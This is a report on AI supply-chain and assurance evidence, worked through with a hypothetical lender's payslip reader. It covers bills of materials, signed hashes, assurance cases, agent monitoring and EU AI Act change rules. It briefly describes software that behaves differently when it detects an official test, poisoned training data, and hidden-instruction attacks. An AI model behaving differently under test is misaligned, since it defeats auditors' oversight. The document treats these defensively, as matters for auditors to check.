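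### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, just as a manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts of a product. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used software library, a company with such a list can quickly look up which of its products contain that library. An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets and models, and records how all the components depend on one another, in a form that other software can read.

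On May 12, 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published guidance on what to include. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's own page about the guidance, describes the list as a map of the AI supply chain, the components in use and their dependencies. The guidance itself, by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), names 50 pieces of information in seven groups:

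| Group | Elements | What it covers | Example from the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with what tool | The risk team, on March 12 |
| System-level properties | 9 | The components, the data flows between them, the intended use | The income figure goes from the language model to the scoring model |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, training method, license, known limitations | The language model, version 2.4 |
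| Datasets | 10 | Content, origin, sensitivity, hash | The 2,000 test payslips |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on | The supplier's servers |
| Security properties | 4 | Defenses, certificates, known vulnerabilities | The input filter |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, and operating figures such as uptime | Time-outs at the end of the month |

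The system-level group has a place to record the connections between components, and NIST's draft templates do not. But none of the 50 elements is for accuracy. The performance indicators cover resistance to manipulation and figures such as response time, so the lender would have to put its 96% figure in the model's description or link to the report. A list can therefore have an entry for every element and still not include a validation result.

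The elements are voluntary. The working group writes that such a list "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure. Organizations also have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. An entry for a software library does little for the lender until a program compares it with newly published flaws. The AI elements add to those for ordinary software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out.

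Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software bills of materials from 2021 to 2025, liked much of the guidance but doubts that organizations can apply all of it consistently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* quotes him as saying that many of the groups are "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organizations. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, he objected to the name "minimum elements" because nobody has to provide them.

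In one example from *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), one company might fill in the element "security controls" with "input filter" and another with a 40-page security policy, and a customer could not compare the two. Friedman and Leiserson would start with a shorter list, mostly of names, versions, suppliers, licenses and hashes. Dmitry Raidman, who has built a tool that generates AI bills of materials, was more positive. He told CyberScoop that the guidance covers 80% to 90% of what organizations need, but not enough about what happens while a system is running.

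Some information will be missing whatever the format. The developers of many of the largest commercial models treat their training data as a trade secret, so Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording each gap as a "known unknown". The lender's entry for the language model's training data would be "not disclosed by the supplier". An auditor can then tell a supplier's refusal from the lender's oversight. (Some cryptographic proofs can establish a fact about secret data without revealing the data.)

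### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a fingerprint that software calculates from the contents of a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. If an auditor recalculates the hash of the test report and gets the value that staff wrote down in March, the report is the same as it was in March.

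Someone who changes the report could also replace the hash in the lender's records. A digital signature protects against this. The signer has a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the report's hash to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The check fails if the report has changed or if someone signed it with a different private key.

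A valid signature is strong evidence that someone with access to the risk team's private key signed this document and that nobody has changed it since. But it is not evidence that the contents are true. The signature would be just as valid if a tester had typed 1,960 correct readings instead of 1,920, or if a thief had used the private key to sign an invented report.

A signature doesn't prove when a document was signed, because the signer's own computer supplies the date. To be sure that the head of lending signed the accuracy thresholds a week before the test, an auditor should ask for a timestamp from an independent service.

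The lender can hash its scoring model, its test payslips, its instructions to the language model and its reports, but not the language model itself, which runs on the supplier's servers. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises authors who don't have the file to mark the hash as unknown. The lender can improve slightly on this by asking the supplier to state the hash of each new version in a signed document.

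That still doesn't confirm that the servers run the model with that hash. Staff could submit the same few hundred payslips every week and compare the readings. A sudden change would suggest that the supplier had switched models, though unchanged readings would not prove that the model was the same.

### A record for one claim

CycloneDX is an open format for bills of materials that began in OWASP, a software security community. Ecma's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) made version 1.7 an international standard. One part of the format, called declarations, holds claims and evidence. Each item has its own identifier that other items can refer to, so one test report can support several claims.

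CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to Attestations* explains the fields with examples from security, such as a requirement to train all developers. The fields also suit other subjects, and CycloneDX's *Attestations* includes components and services among the things that a claim can be about. The lender's record for the payslip reader might look like this in readable form:

| Field | What it holds | The lender's entry |
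|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The rule that the organization has to meet | Correct on at least 95% of all payslips and at least 90% of handwritten ones |
| Target | What the claim is about | Payslip reader, version 2.4. Model hash 7c1e… (stated by the supplier). Instructions hash a94b… |
| Claim | What the organization asserts about the target | Reads the net pay correctly on at least 95% of uploaded payslips |
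| Evidence | Results that support the claim | Test report of March 12, hash 3f0d…: 1,920 of 2,000 correct (95.1% to 96.9%) |
| Counter-evidence | Results that contradict all or part of the claim | Same report: 88 of 100 handwritten payslips correct (82% to 94%) |
| Reasoning | Why the claim holds despite any counter-evidence | Random sample of recent uploads that nobody had used to adjust the reader |
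| Mitigation | What the organization does about a weakness | Clerks read handwritten payslips |
| Conformance | How far the claims meet the requirement, from 0 to 1 | 0.5: the reader met one threshold of two |
| Confidence | A score and the reasons for it | 0.8: the lender cannot check the model's hash itself |
| Expiry | The date after which the evidence is no longer valid | September 12 |
| Signature | Who vouches for the record | Head of the risk team |

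The target has two hashes because the reader's accuracy depends on the lender's instructions as well as on the model. If staff reword the instructions, their hash changes, and anyone who compares the new hash with the recorded one can see that the 96% was measured on a different setup.

The handwriting result does not refute the claim about uploads in general, since the 2,000 payslips include the handwritten ones. But the whole interval for handwritten payslips is below 95%, so the claim does not hold for them. A customer who saw only the 96% could easily assume the reader works equally well on every kind of payslip. CycloneDX has a field for such results, but an author can leave it empty.

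The conformance score is easy to interpret when it counts steps toward a goal. In CycloneDX's example, an organization that must train all 100 of its employees scores 0.7 after training 70. The lender's 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a reader that fails one of its two thresholds is not half valid. The written rationale next to the score is more informative than the number.

The guide includes confidence in an example but doesn't define the scale. The lender's 0.8 can be read as a probability only if the lender explains how it arrived at the figure.

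The expiry field is optional and takes a date, so the lender can't enter "until the next version". The hashes in the target serve that purpose. A date is still useful when the software stays the same but the payslips change.

An organization can also write its own requirements in the format, so a conformance score of 1 may mean only that it met easy requirements. The format also accepts a scanned image of a handwritten signature, which anyone can copy onto another document. CycloneDX describes such an image as less secure than a digital signature.

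Ecma notes that the standard does not include a way to verify that a bill of materials is accurate or complete. Authors can label it as complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness, but the label is also a claim made by the author.

### From the training data to the running system

The lender trained the scoring model itself, so an auditor can ask for evidence that the model was trained on the loan records the lender describes, as well as for the hash of the finished model.

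Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a chain of signed hashes to answer such questions. For the scoring model, the chain would run like this:

1. Staff hash and sign the loan records and the code that trains the model.
2. The record of the training run refers to both hashes. The run produces the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned, and these get a signed hash of their own.
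3. A configuration record links the weights to the training data behind them.
4. The record of the running system refers to that configuration and to the code that runs the model.

An auditor can follow the references from the running system back to the data, and staff can follow them forward. If staff discover that a fraud ring planted loans in last year's records, they can look up every model trained on those records. They can also look up every model whose training code used a library in which someone has found a security flaw.

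Safronov and colleagues say that TAIBOM helps detect poisoned training data, among other problems. A hash can show that someone altered the data after staff signed them, but the fraud ring's loans were already in the data when staff signed them, so every check would pass. The researchers caution that their use of "trusted" does not mean secure, because the chain depends on honest data providers and signers. They also have no procedure yet for withdrawing signatures when a component turns out to be compromised.

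In the lender's case, the auditor is checking the work of the same people who sign the records. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this by having the training platform keep the record. The developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings. The platform trains the model in a closed environment, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting bill of materials with its own key. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to falsify the record.

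In one test, producing the bill of materials took only 0.4 seconds, compared with 231 seconds for training. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected unauthorized changes to the files. However, it accepts only a few approved kinds of training on tables and images. The platform might accept the lender's scoring model, a small network with 12 inputs, but it would not accept the supplier's language model.

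AIBoMGen is a prototype. Its record stops at the end of training, so the lender would still have to compare the hash of the model on its own servers with the hash the platform signed. The platform also accepts poisoned data in a valid format, because it does not check the data's quality or the intentions behind them. The auditor has to trust the platform instead of the lender, which is an improvement only if the platform is independent and well protected.

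### Why a complete list was not enough at Johns Hopkins

Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a bill of materials to find out how much it could show about security. They developed their AI Risk Scanning framework from three pilot studies.

The bill of materials designed in the first pilot had ten categories, from training data and performance to ethics. It could make a model's supply chain much more transparent, but a complete form was not enough to understand the model's security. Many entries depended on statements by the model's publisher that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to do at scale.

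In the second, they tried the form on the laboratory's internal language-model platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the questions asked for information that the publishers had never released. The researchers also concluded that a list of ingredients does not show how they interact to create a weakness. For example, the lender's list would include the input filter and the language model, but it could easily omit whether both examine the same image. The defense against hidden text depends on both doing so.

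For the third pilot, the researchers therefore built the framework around known attacks. It has 41 fields in five groups:

- identity and integrity, such as the hash of every file
- safe file formats
- the model's structure, including any add-ons
- tests on the running model
- evaluation results and the cutoff date of the training data

Only eight of the fields are mandatory, and none of them records a test of the running model. Where possible, software fills in the fields by scanning the model.

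The researchers tried this on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They added a file in a format that can run hidden code when loaded, and they changed a single byte in a weights file. The framework blocked both attempts. Because there were only two, each of a kind that one of the checks was built to catch, they show that the checks work but not how often a determined attacker would get past them.

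Detecting contaminated training data was harder. In a very small trial, the framework's measure reached an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Nathanson and colleagues treat such results as leads to investigate.

The framework covers only single, text-only models. It leaves out tools, agents and attacks that arrive through the surrounding application. Whether evidence about separate components supports a claim about a whole system is a separate question. The lender's payslip reader is outside the framework's scope because it reads images. Even for a text model, only the supplier could run the scans, because only it has the files.

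### SPDX and CycloneDX

The main alternative to CycloneDX is SPDX, a Linux Foundation format that is also an ISO/IEC standard. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a working group with more than 90 participants extended SPDX to AI. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, choosing ones that real projects could probably fill in. Those 36 fields became part of SPDX 3.0 in April 2024.

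Nathanson and colleagues compared 26 of their own fields with both formats:

| Information | Number of fields | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, identifier, version, license | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of every file | 1 | No | Yes |
| Lists of all files and of binary programs | 2 | No | Yes |
| The model from which this one derives | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results, benchmarks, training cutoff | 4 | Yes | No |
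| Loading rules, add-ons, signatures, tests for backdoors and similar | 14 | No | No |

SPDX covers nine of the fields and CycloneDX covers seven. The researchers concluded from this that SPDX fits their framework well and that CycloneDX hardly overlaps with it, which seems a strong conclusion to draw from a difference of two fields. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write SPDX's AI fields, call the core capabilities of the two formats comparable.

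Safronov and colleagues criticize both formats because neither creates cryptographic links between the data, the code and the finished model. They also write that SPDX has no structured way to describe where a dataset came from or what role it plays. That is hard to reconcile with Rajbahadur and colleagues' description of SPDX 3.0, which has a separate set of fields for a dataset's origin, processing and intended use.

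The disagreement is partly about what counts as coverage. In Nathanson and colleagues' comparison, CycloneDX has no counterpart for evaluation results, but Ecma describes standardized model cards in version 1.7, and the evidence field in a declaration can hold any test result. The lender can use that field to attach a test for backdoors but isn't required to, so the record doesn't look incomplete if the test was never run.

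Cryptographic links are also possible in CycloneDX. AIBoMGen produces its bills of materials in that format and attaches a signed record of the training run. The lender can therefore choose a format on practical grounds, such as which one its customers' software reads. CycloneDX's fields for claims and counter-evidence are a good reason to use it for the payslip reader.

### What software can check automatically

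A program can check records like the lender's every night. To find out what such a program would notice, the lender's staff could run it on altered copies of the payslip record:

| What staff change | Does the program notice? |
|---|---|
| They delete the link to the test report | Yes. The claim has no evidence |
| They change 1,920 to 1,960 in the report | Yes. The report's hash no longer matches |
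| They put new instructions into service | Yes. Their hash differs from the one in the target |
| They set the date to September 13 | Yes. The evidence has expired |
| They delete the handwriting result | Only if it has a rule that each threshold needs its own result |
| They repeat the test on 2,000 unusually clear scans and sign a new report | No |
| They repeat the test on payslips they had used to adjust the reader, and sign a new report | No |

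Software can detect evidence that is missing, altered or out of date, because staff can write a rule for each of these. What it detects depends on those rules. If the lender had required only 95% overall, the record would have passed every check even with the handwriting result deleted. An auditor should therefore read the requirements before the list of passed checks.

Software can also check some aspects of quality. It can recalculate the confidence interval from the 1,920 correct readings, or reject any test with fewer than 300 payslips. By comparing hashes, it can find test payslips that are exact copies of those staff used to adjust the reader. It would miss near-copies, such as one person's payslips from consecutive months, because their hashes differ.

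Vandendriessche and colleagues go further and suggest a program that reads bills of materials and checks whether each model meets the requirements of the AI Act. It could confirm that a provider has declared an accuracy figure and attached a signed test report, but it could not determine whether 96% is an "appropriate level" of accuracy, because the record does not describe the consequences of errors.

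A language model could read the test report and point out that a sample of clear scans looks too easy. But it could not tell from a well-written report whether staff drew the 2,000 payslips at random. To find out, someone has to compare the sample with the lender's log of everything applicants uploaded in January and February.

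## When does evidence about the parts support a claim about the whole system?

Most of the lender's evidence concerns one component at a time, but an applicant gets a decision from the whole system. The payslip reader gets 96% of payslips right. Suppose that the scoring model, given the correct income, puts 95% of applications in the right risk band. How often both are right depends on whether their errors fall on the same applications:

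| Where the errors fall | Both right | Applications with an error, out of 4,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same application | 96% + 95% − 100% = 91% | 360 |
| Independently of each other | 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2% | 352 |
| Every reading error on an application that the scoring model also gets wrong | 95% | 200 |

Some overlap is likely. Handwritten payslips often come from small employers, and if few of their workers have borrowed from the lender before, the scoring model will also be weaker on those workers. Without data on the overlap, the lender can claim only 91%.

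Even this figure is not the share of correct decisions, because a reading that is one cent off won't change the risk band. A system can also do better than its parts. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector is right on 80% of camera frames. The car goes by the majority of several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Consecutive frames look almost the same, though, so the real gain could be much smaller.

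### A failure that no component test finds

An American company in Prague issues its payslips in English. One of its employees, who earns 35,000 Czech koruna a month (less than $2,000), applies for a loan. The payslip reader correctly returns the net pay, 35,000. Its output has fields for the employer, the date and the amount but none for the currency, so the scoring model treats the figure as $35,000 and gives the applicant an excellent score.

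Both components would pass their own tests, because the reader's test compares its figure with the number on the payslip and the scoring model's test uses incomes in dollars. The lender's fraud check would find nothing wrong, because it compares the reader's figure with the applicant's bank statement, which also shows 35,000.

Finding this failure requires testing the components together. Hawkins and colleagues require tests of the integrated system in realistic scenarios, judged against both the system's requirements and the model's. For the lender, that means running whole applications from upload to decision. A silent trial can serve the same purpose.

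Neither helps unless the cases include the combination that fails. If one application in 2,000 has a payslip in a foreign currency, a random sample of 400 will contain none about 82% of the time. So the staff should also list what each component assumes about its input, such as the currency, the pay period and whether the amount is before or after tax, and write a test for each assumption.

### An assurance case for the lending system

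An assurance case can set out why results about the parts add up to a claim about the whole. It divides a top claim into sub-claims, each with its own evidence, and gives the argument that joins them. A small one for the lender might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For applicants with a printed payslip, the system puts at least 88% of applications in the right risk band |
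| Argument | The band is right if the reading is right, the income reaches the scoring model unchanged, and the scoring model is right. At worst, no two errors coincide, and the error rates of 5%, 1% and 6% add up to 12% |
| Sub-claim A | The reader gets at least 95% of printed payslips right. Evidence: 1,832 of 1,900 correct (95.6% to 97.3%) |
| Sub-claim B | In at least 99% of applications, the scoring model receives the same income that the reader found. Evidence: 400 whole applications without a failure |
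| Sub-claim C | Given the correct income, the scoring model is right on at least 94% of applications. Evidence: 1,900 of 2,000 correct (94.0% to 96.0%) |
| Recorded doubt | All 400 applications in the test for sub-claim B were in dollars |

In engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous assurance cases, distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because all the test applications are in dollars. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an actual application in which 35,000 koruna was treated as $35,000.

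People often record such doubts haphazardly or not at all. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers to work out what a record should contain. Some of their main items, filled in for the lender, would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | A clerk noticed an applicant with an income of $35,000 a month |
| Where it applies | The connection between payslip reader 2.4 and scoring model 3.1 |
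| Rationale | The reader's output has no field for the currency, and no test included a foreign one |
| Response | The input filter now sends payslips in other currencies to a clerk. The top claim covers only pay in US dollars |
| Residual risk | Canadian and Australian payslips also use the dollar sign |
| Look again when | The lender enters a new country, or staff change the filter or the reader's output |

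The residual risk is useful to an auditor, who can upload a Canadian payslip and check how the system handles it. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two systems but have not yet studied whether other engineers find them helpful.

### How AMLAS builds the argument

The method that Hawkins and colleagues describe, AMLAS, comes from the University of York and is for safety-critical systems that use machine learning. It has six stages, which engineers work through while they develop the model. For the lender's scoring model, they would be:

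1. **Scoping.** Staff decide what the system needs from the scoring model, taking into account that a loan officer reviews the result.
2. **Requirements.** They turn that need into something measurable, such as the right risk band for 94% of applications.
3. **Data.** They specify what the loan records must cover, then check that they do.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and document their choices.
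5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on data kept out of training.
6. **Deployment.** Staff connect the model to the other components, test the whole, and plan how to notice and handle its errors.

In one of AMLAS's examples, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing. At the requirements stage, this becomes a rule that each rectangle the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. This stage is harder than it looks because someone has to justify the claim that a model which obeys the rule will help the car avoid people.

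Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template that the engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. This takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars, notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Its top claim is that the component meets the requirements given to it, on the explicit assumption that those requirements are correct. The assurance case for the whole system has to justify them. If nobody at the lender thought to include currency in the requirements, the scoring model could have a flawless AMLAS case and still treat koruna as dollars.

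The method also focuses on models that learn from labeled examples before release. The scoring model is one of these, but the lender can't carry out the data and learning stages for a language model it bought.

### Confirmation bias

Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe may look only for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, as saying that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made a similar criticism of safety cases in general.

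Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped write AMLAS, reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. According to research cited by Hobbs (2015) in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

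The remedy in *Assurance 2.0* is to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. Suppose C is that the system handles foreign currencies correctly, and E is that all 400 test applications passed. If every application was in dollars, they would have passed whether or not C is true. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the test is no evidence about currencies. If 20 of the applications had been in koruna, a system that ignores currencies would almost certainly have failed. If there were a 1% chance that a checking mistake hid the failure, the ratio would be about 100, which is strong evidence for C.

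The formula helps only if someone thinks of the alternative. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for defeaters can also suffer from confirmation bias. The lender could give the task to someone who gains nothing from the system's approval and count the doubts that person raised, since a case with no recorded doubts more likely reflects a weak search than a perfect system.

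### False precision

The lender's staff could summarize their assurance case in one number by combining their doubts about its sub-claims. The lower end of a 95% interval is above the true value in about one test in 40, so they might put their doubt about sub-claims A and C at 2.5% each, and their doubt about sub-claim B, which relies on the rule of three, at 5%. These doubts add up to 10%, so the staff would be at least 90% confident that all three sub-claims are true. If the doubts are independent, multiplying the confidences gives 90.3%.

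But this 90% accounts only for chance in the sampling. The staff could have calculated the same figure the day before the clerk noticed the koruna, when the test for sub-claim B had a gap that the figure did not reflect.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined for NASA 12 ways of calculating confidence in an assurance argument. Most proposals included an example with a result that looked plausible, but little evidence that the method was trustworthy in general. For nine of the 12, Graydon and Holloway found cases in which the result was implausible. They concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

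Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead as well. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that numbers can mislead, citing the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite their engineers' concerns. They therefore assess the logic first, then the defeaters, and calculate a number only at the end, mainly to find weak points and decide where more evidence is worth gathering.

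They have also stopped recommending the two calculations above for general use. Both lower confidence with every added sub-claim, even one that supports the same conclusion in a different way. Their new method treats these situations differently, and they show that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it. That is progress, but it does not replace the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

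These calculations are least helpful for the highest-stakes cases, which need the most confidence. If a case has 20 sub-claims and needs 99.9% confidence overall, adding up the doubts allows an average of only 0.005% doubt per sub-claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried both calculations on a fragment of a case about AI-assisted hacking, and left open whether any practical method can reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms.

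### Agents

The lender's components always run in the same order. Suppose the lender instead used an agent that could, at each step, ask for another document, query the applicant's bank, rerun the payslip reader or consult the scoring model. Over six steps, these four actions allow 4,096 different sequences. Showing a failure rate below 1% for each sequence separately would take more than 1.2 million tests.

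Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that evidence about an agent should cover its trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of situations and actions, and not just its components or final answer. In one of their examples, a hospital agent answers a patient after an operation. It retrieves a blood test that is 105 minutes old, although the limit for medication advice is 60 minutes. It then treats a new symptom as routine and drafts advice without alerting a nurse. The database returned a valid record, the classifier had met its accuracy target in tests, and the message was fluent, but the patient got unsafe advice.

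They propose research in four areas:

- rules, in a form that software can check, for what an agent must do, may do and must never do
- test generators that look for rare and harmful sequences
- monitors that detect when an agent's behavior is drifting and trigger new tests
- records that let a person reconstruct and challenge what the agent did

The lender's rule might be that the agent never approves a loan based on a bank balance more than a day old. The rule covers every sequence, including untested ones, and a monitor can block a violation before the money goes out. But such rules protect only against dangers someone has foreseen.

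Mirto and colleagues have not tested these proposals. They reviewed 262 papers, chosen by a single reviewer, and sorted them by what each one mainly evaluates. Two people did the sorting independently and agreed on 86% of the papers, which shows that the categories are usable but not that they are complete. The largest group, 105 papers, concerned how well agents behave, usually measured with benchmarks. Only 14 concerned whether evidence stays valid over time. They invented the hospital case, two others like it and the thresholds in all three. The paper is therefore good evidence of what researchers have neglected, but it does not show that agents built according to its proposals would fail less often.

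### What a new version does to the evidence

Suppose the supplier replaces version 2.4 of the language model with version 2.5. The lender's records link each claim to the components it covers, so staff can look up every claim that depends on the payslip reader. These claims lapse, meaning their evidence no longer applies to the system in use, though the claims may still be true.

| Claim | After the update | What to rerun |
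|---|---|---|
| The reader gets at least 95% of printed payslips right | Lapses | The accuracy test, on new payslips and with repeated readings |
| The income reaches the scoring model unchanged | Lapses, because version 2.5 may write amounts differently | The test on 400 whole applications |
| Hidden instructions rarely produce a false income | Lapses | The prepared attacks and the testers' campaigns |
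| The input filter blocks 98.5% of the prepared attacks | Survives | Nothing |
| Given the correct income, the scoring model is right on at least 94% of applications | Survives | Nothing |
| The Shapley values match scoring model 3.1 | Survives | Nothing |
| Staff can restore the previous version within 4 hours | Lapses, because the drill went from 2.4 to 2.3 | The drill, from 2.5 to 2.4 |
| The whole system puts at least 88% of applications in the right band | Lapses along with the sub-claims | The calculation, once the new results are in |

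The claim about the scoring model still applies because it includes the condition "given the correct income". If the staff had tested the scoring model on incomes supplied by version 2.4, the result would depend on both components and would lapse as well. Separate claims with explicit conditions take more work at first but reduce later testing.

The staff still need to test whole applications even if the new payslip reader scores higher. Suppose version 2.4 left the amount blank on the blurriest 2% of payslips, and a clerk read those. Version 2.5 always returns a figure, but gets half of these payslips wrong. The accuracy test counts a blank as an error, so version 2.5 scores one percentage point higher. But 40 applications a month now reach the scoring model with the wrong income, from payslips that a clerk would probably have read correctly.

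Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage, including the tests of the integrated system, for every update. Mirto and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes invalidate which evidence. For the lender, such changes would include a new model, a reworded instruction or a new output format.

### When a changed system counts as a new one

Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system legally makes it a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. The provider must complete this assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market or into service. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

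Ferrario (2026) points out in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that providers and regulators therefore have to judge whether an updated system is still the same one. The wording leaves room for dispute because Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while Recital 128, which explains the term, covers changes that may affect it. The recital gives a new operating system as an example. A new language model could easily fall under the recital even if every test result stays the same.

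Ferrario suggests comparing three things before and after the change. For the lender's update, they would be:

- **Function:** the system still reads payslips and rates loan applications, so this is the same.
- **Trustworthiness profile**, meaning the requirements for working properly and how to measure them: the lender still requires 95% accuracy on all payslips and 90% on handwritten ones, so this is the same too.
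- **Trustworthiness level**, meaning how well the system meets those requirements: nobody knows until the staff have tested version 2.5.

By this test, the lender can't tell whether it has the same system until it has the new evidence. Ferrario would combine accuracy, safety and other measures into a single rating with a few broad levels, like a car's safety rating, so that small fluctuations don't trigger a new assessment. That is practical, but a combined rating could let better explanations offset worse accuracy, while Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy in its own right. Ferrario presents the test as a way to make such judgments open to inspection, not as a validated procedure for complying with the Act.

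The same question arises for two separate systems. Another lender might use version 2.5 with different instructions and want to rely on this lender's test results. Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for deciding when two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same. Under the three-part test, the other lender would have to show that its purpose, requirements and measured results match this lender's, and by then it would have done much of the testing itself.

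### Approving changes in advance

According to Recital 128, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and assessed it during the original conformity assessment, so it does not require a new assessment. Ferrario considers it untenable to foresee every permissible change, particularly with generative AI, but regular updates from a supplier are easy to foresee.

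US law has a more developed version of this for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and introduce them, and their risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Mirto and colleagues note that the agency has finalized its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, but its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

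The lender could write a similar plan:

| Part | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | A new version of the language model, with the same task and output format |
| Tests | 2,000 new payslips, 400 whole applications in several currencies, the prepared attacks and five new campaigns by testers |
| Condition for release | The interval for printed payslips is entirely above 95%, no income changes on its way to the scoring model, and no attack succeeds that version 2.4 would have stopped |
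| If a test fails | The lender keeps version 2.4 |
| Not covered | Reading other documents, serving other kinds of borrowers, or removing the loan officer's review |

The staff set these conditions before they knew the results, as with the signed thresholds in the validation report. But an outside agency reviews a device maker's plan, while a credit-scoring provider in the EU assesses its own. The lender can keep version 2.4 only while the supplier offers it. After that, clerks have to read the payslips until version 2.5 passes.

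Each new version should have to meet a fixed standard before release. If the plan instead allowed any version at most half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, the reader could be four percentage points less accurate after eight updates, even though each update had followed the plan.

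## What can an auditor conclude from these documents?

The lender and its suppliers produced almost all of the evidence described so far. Suppose a bank is considering buying the lender's loans and hires an outside auditor in June to check that evidence. She can read the lender's records, upload payslips and talk to its staff, but she can't examine the language model because only the supplier has it.

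### Following one claim

The auditor picks the claim that version 2.4 of the payslip reader gets the net pay right on at least 95% of uploaded payslips. Every later component depends on the net pay figure, and the payslip reader could fail to meet the 95% threshold. Before looking at any results, she writes down which tests she will run and what outcome would count against the claim.

She then follows the links in the lender's record to the test report of March 12, whose hash matches, and from there to the 2,000 test payslips. The lender describes these as a random sample of the January and February uploads. Staff saved the seed, the number from which their random number generator started, so she repeats the draw from the upload log and gets the same 2,000 payslips. Staff could still have tried many seeds and kept the one that gave the easiest payslips, so she also compares the sample with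 the whole log. Phone photographs make up 41% of the sample and 40% of the log, and the other proportions are just as close.

Next she checks whether the lender is using the system it tested. She copies the reader's instructions from the live system instead of asking staff for the file, and their hash matches the record. She can't hash the language model, so she picks 200 of the test payslips at random. With the head of lending's permission, she submits them under invented names through the ordinary upload page. She uses the ordinary page because software can behave differently when it detects an official test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 as an example.

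The new readings match the March readings on 196 of the 200 payslips. Two runs in March matched each other on 197, so she has no sign that the supplier has switched models, though this doesn't prove that it hasn't.

She also reads the 200 payslips herself to check the lender's scoring, and finds no mistakes. If staff had marked 40 wrong readings as correct, enough to turn 94% into 96%, a random sample of 200 would have included at least one of them about 99% of the time.

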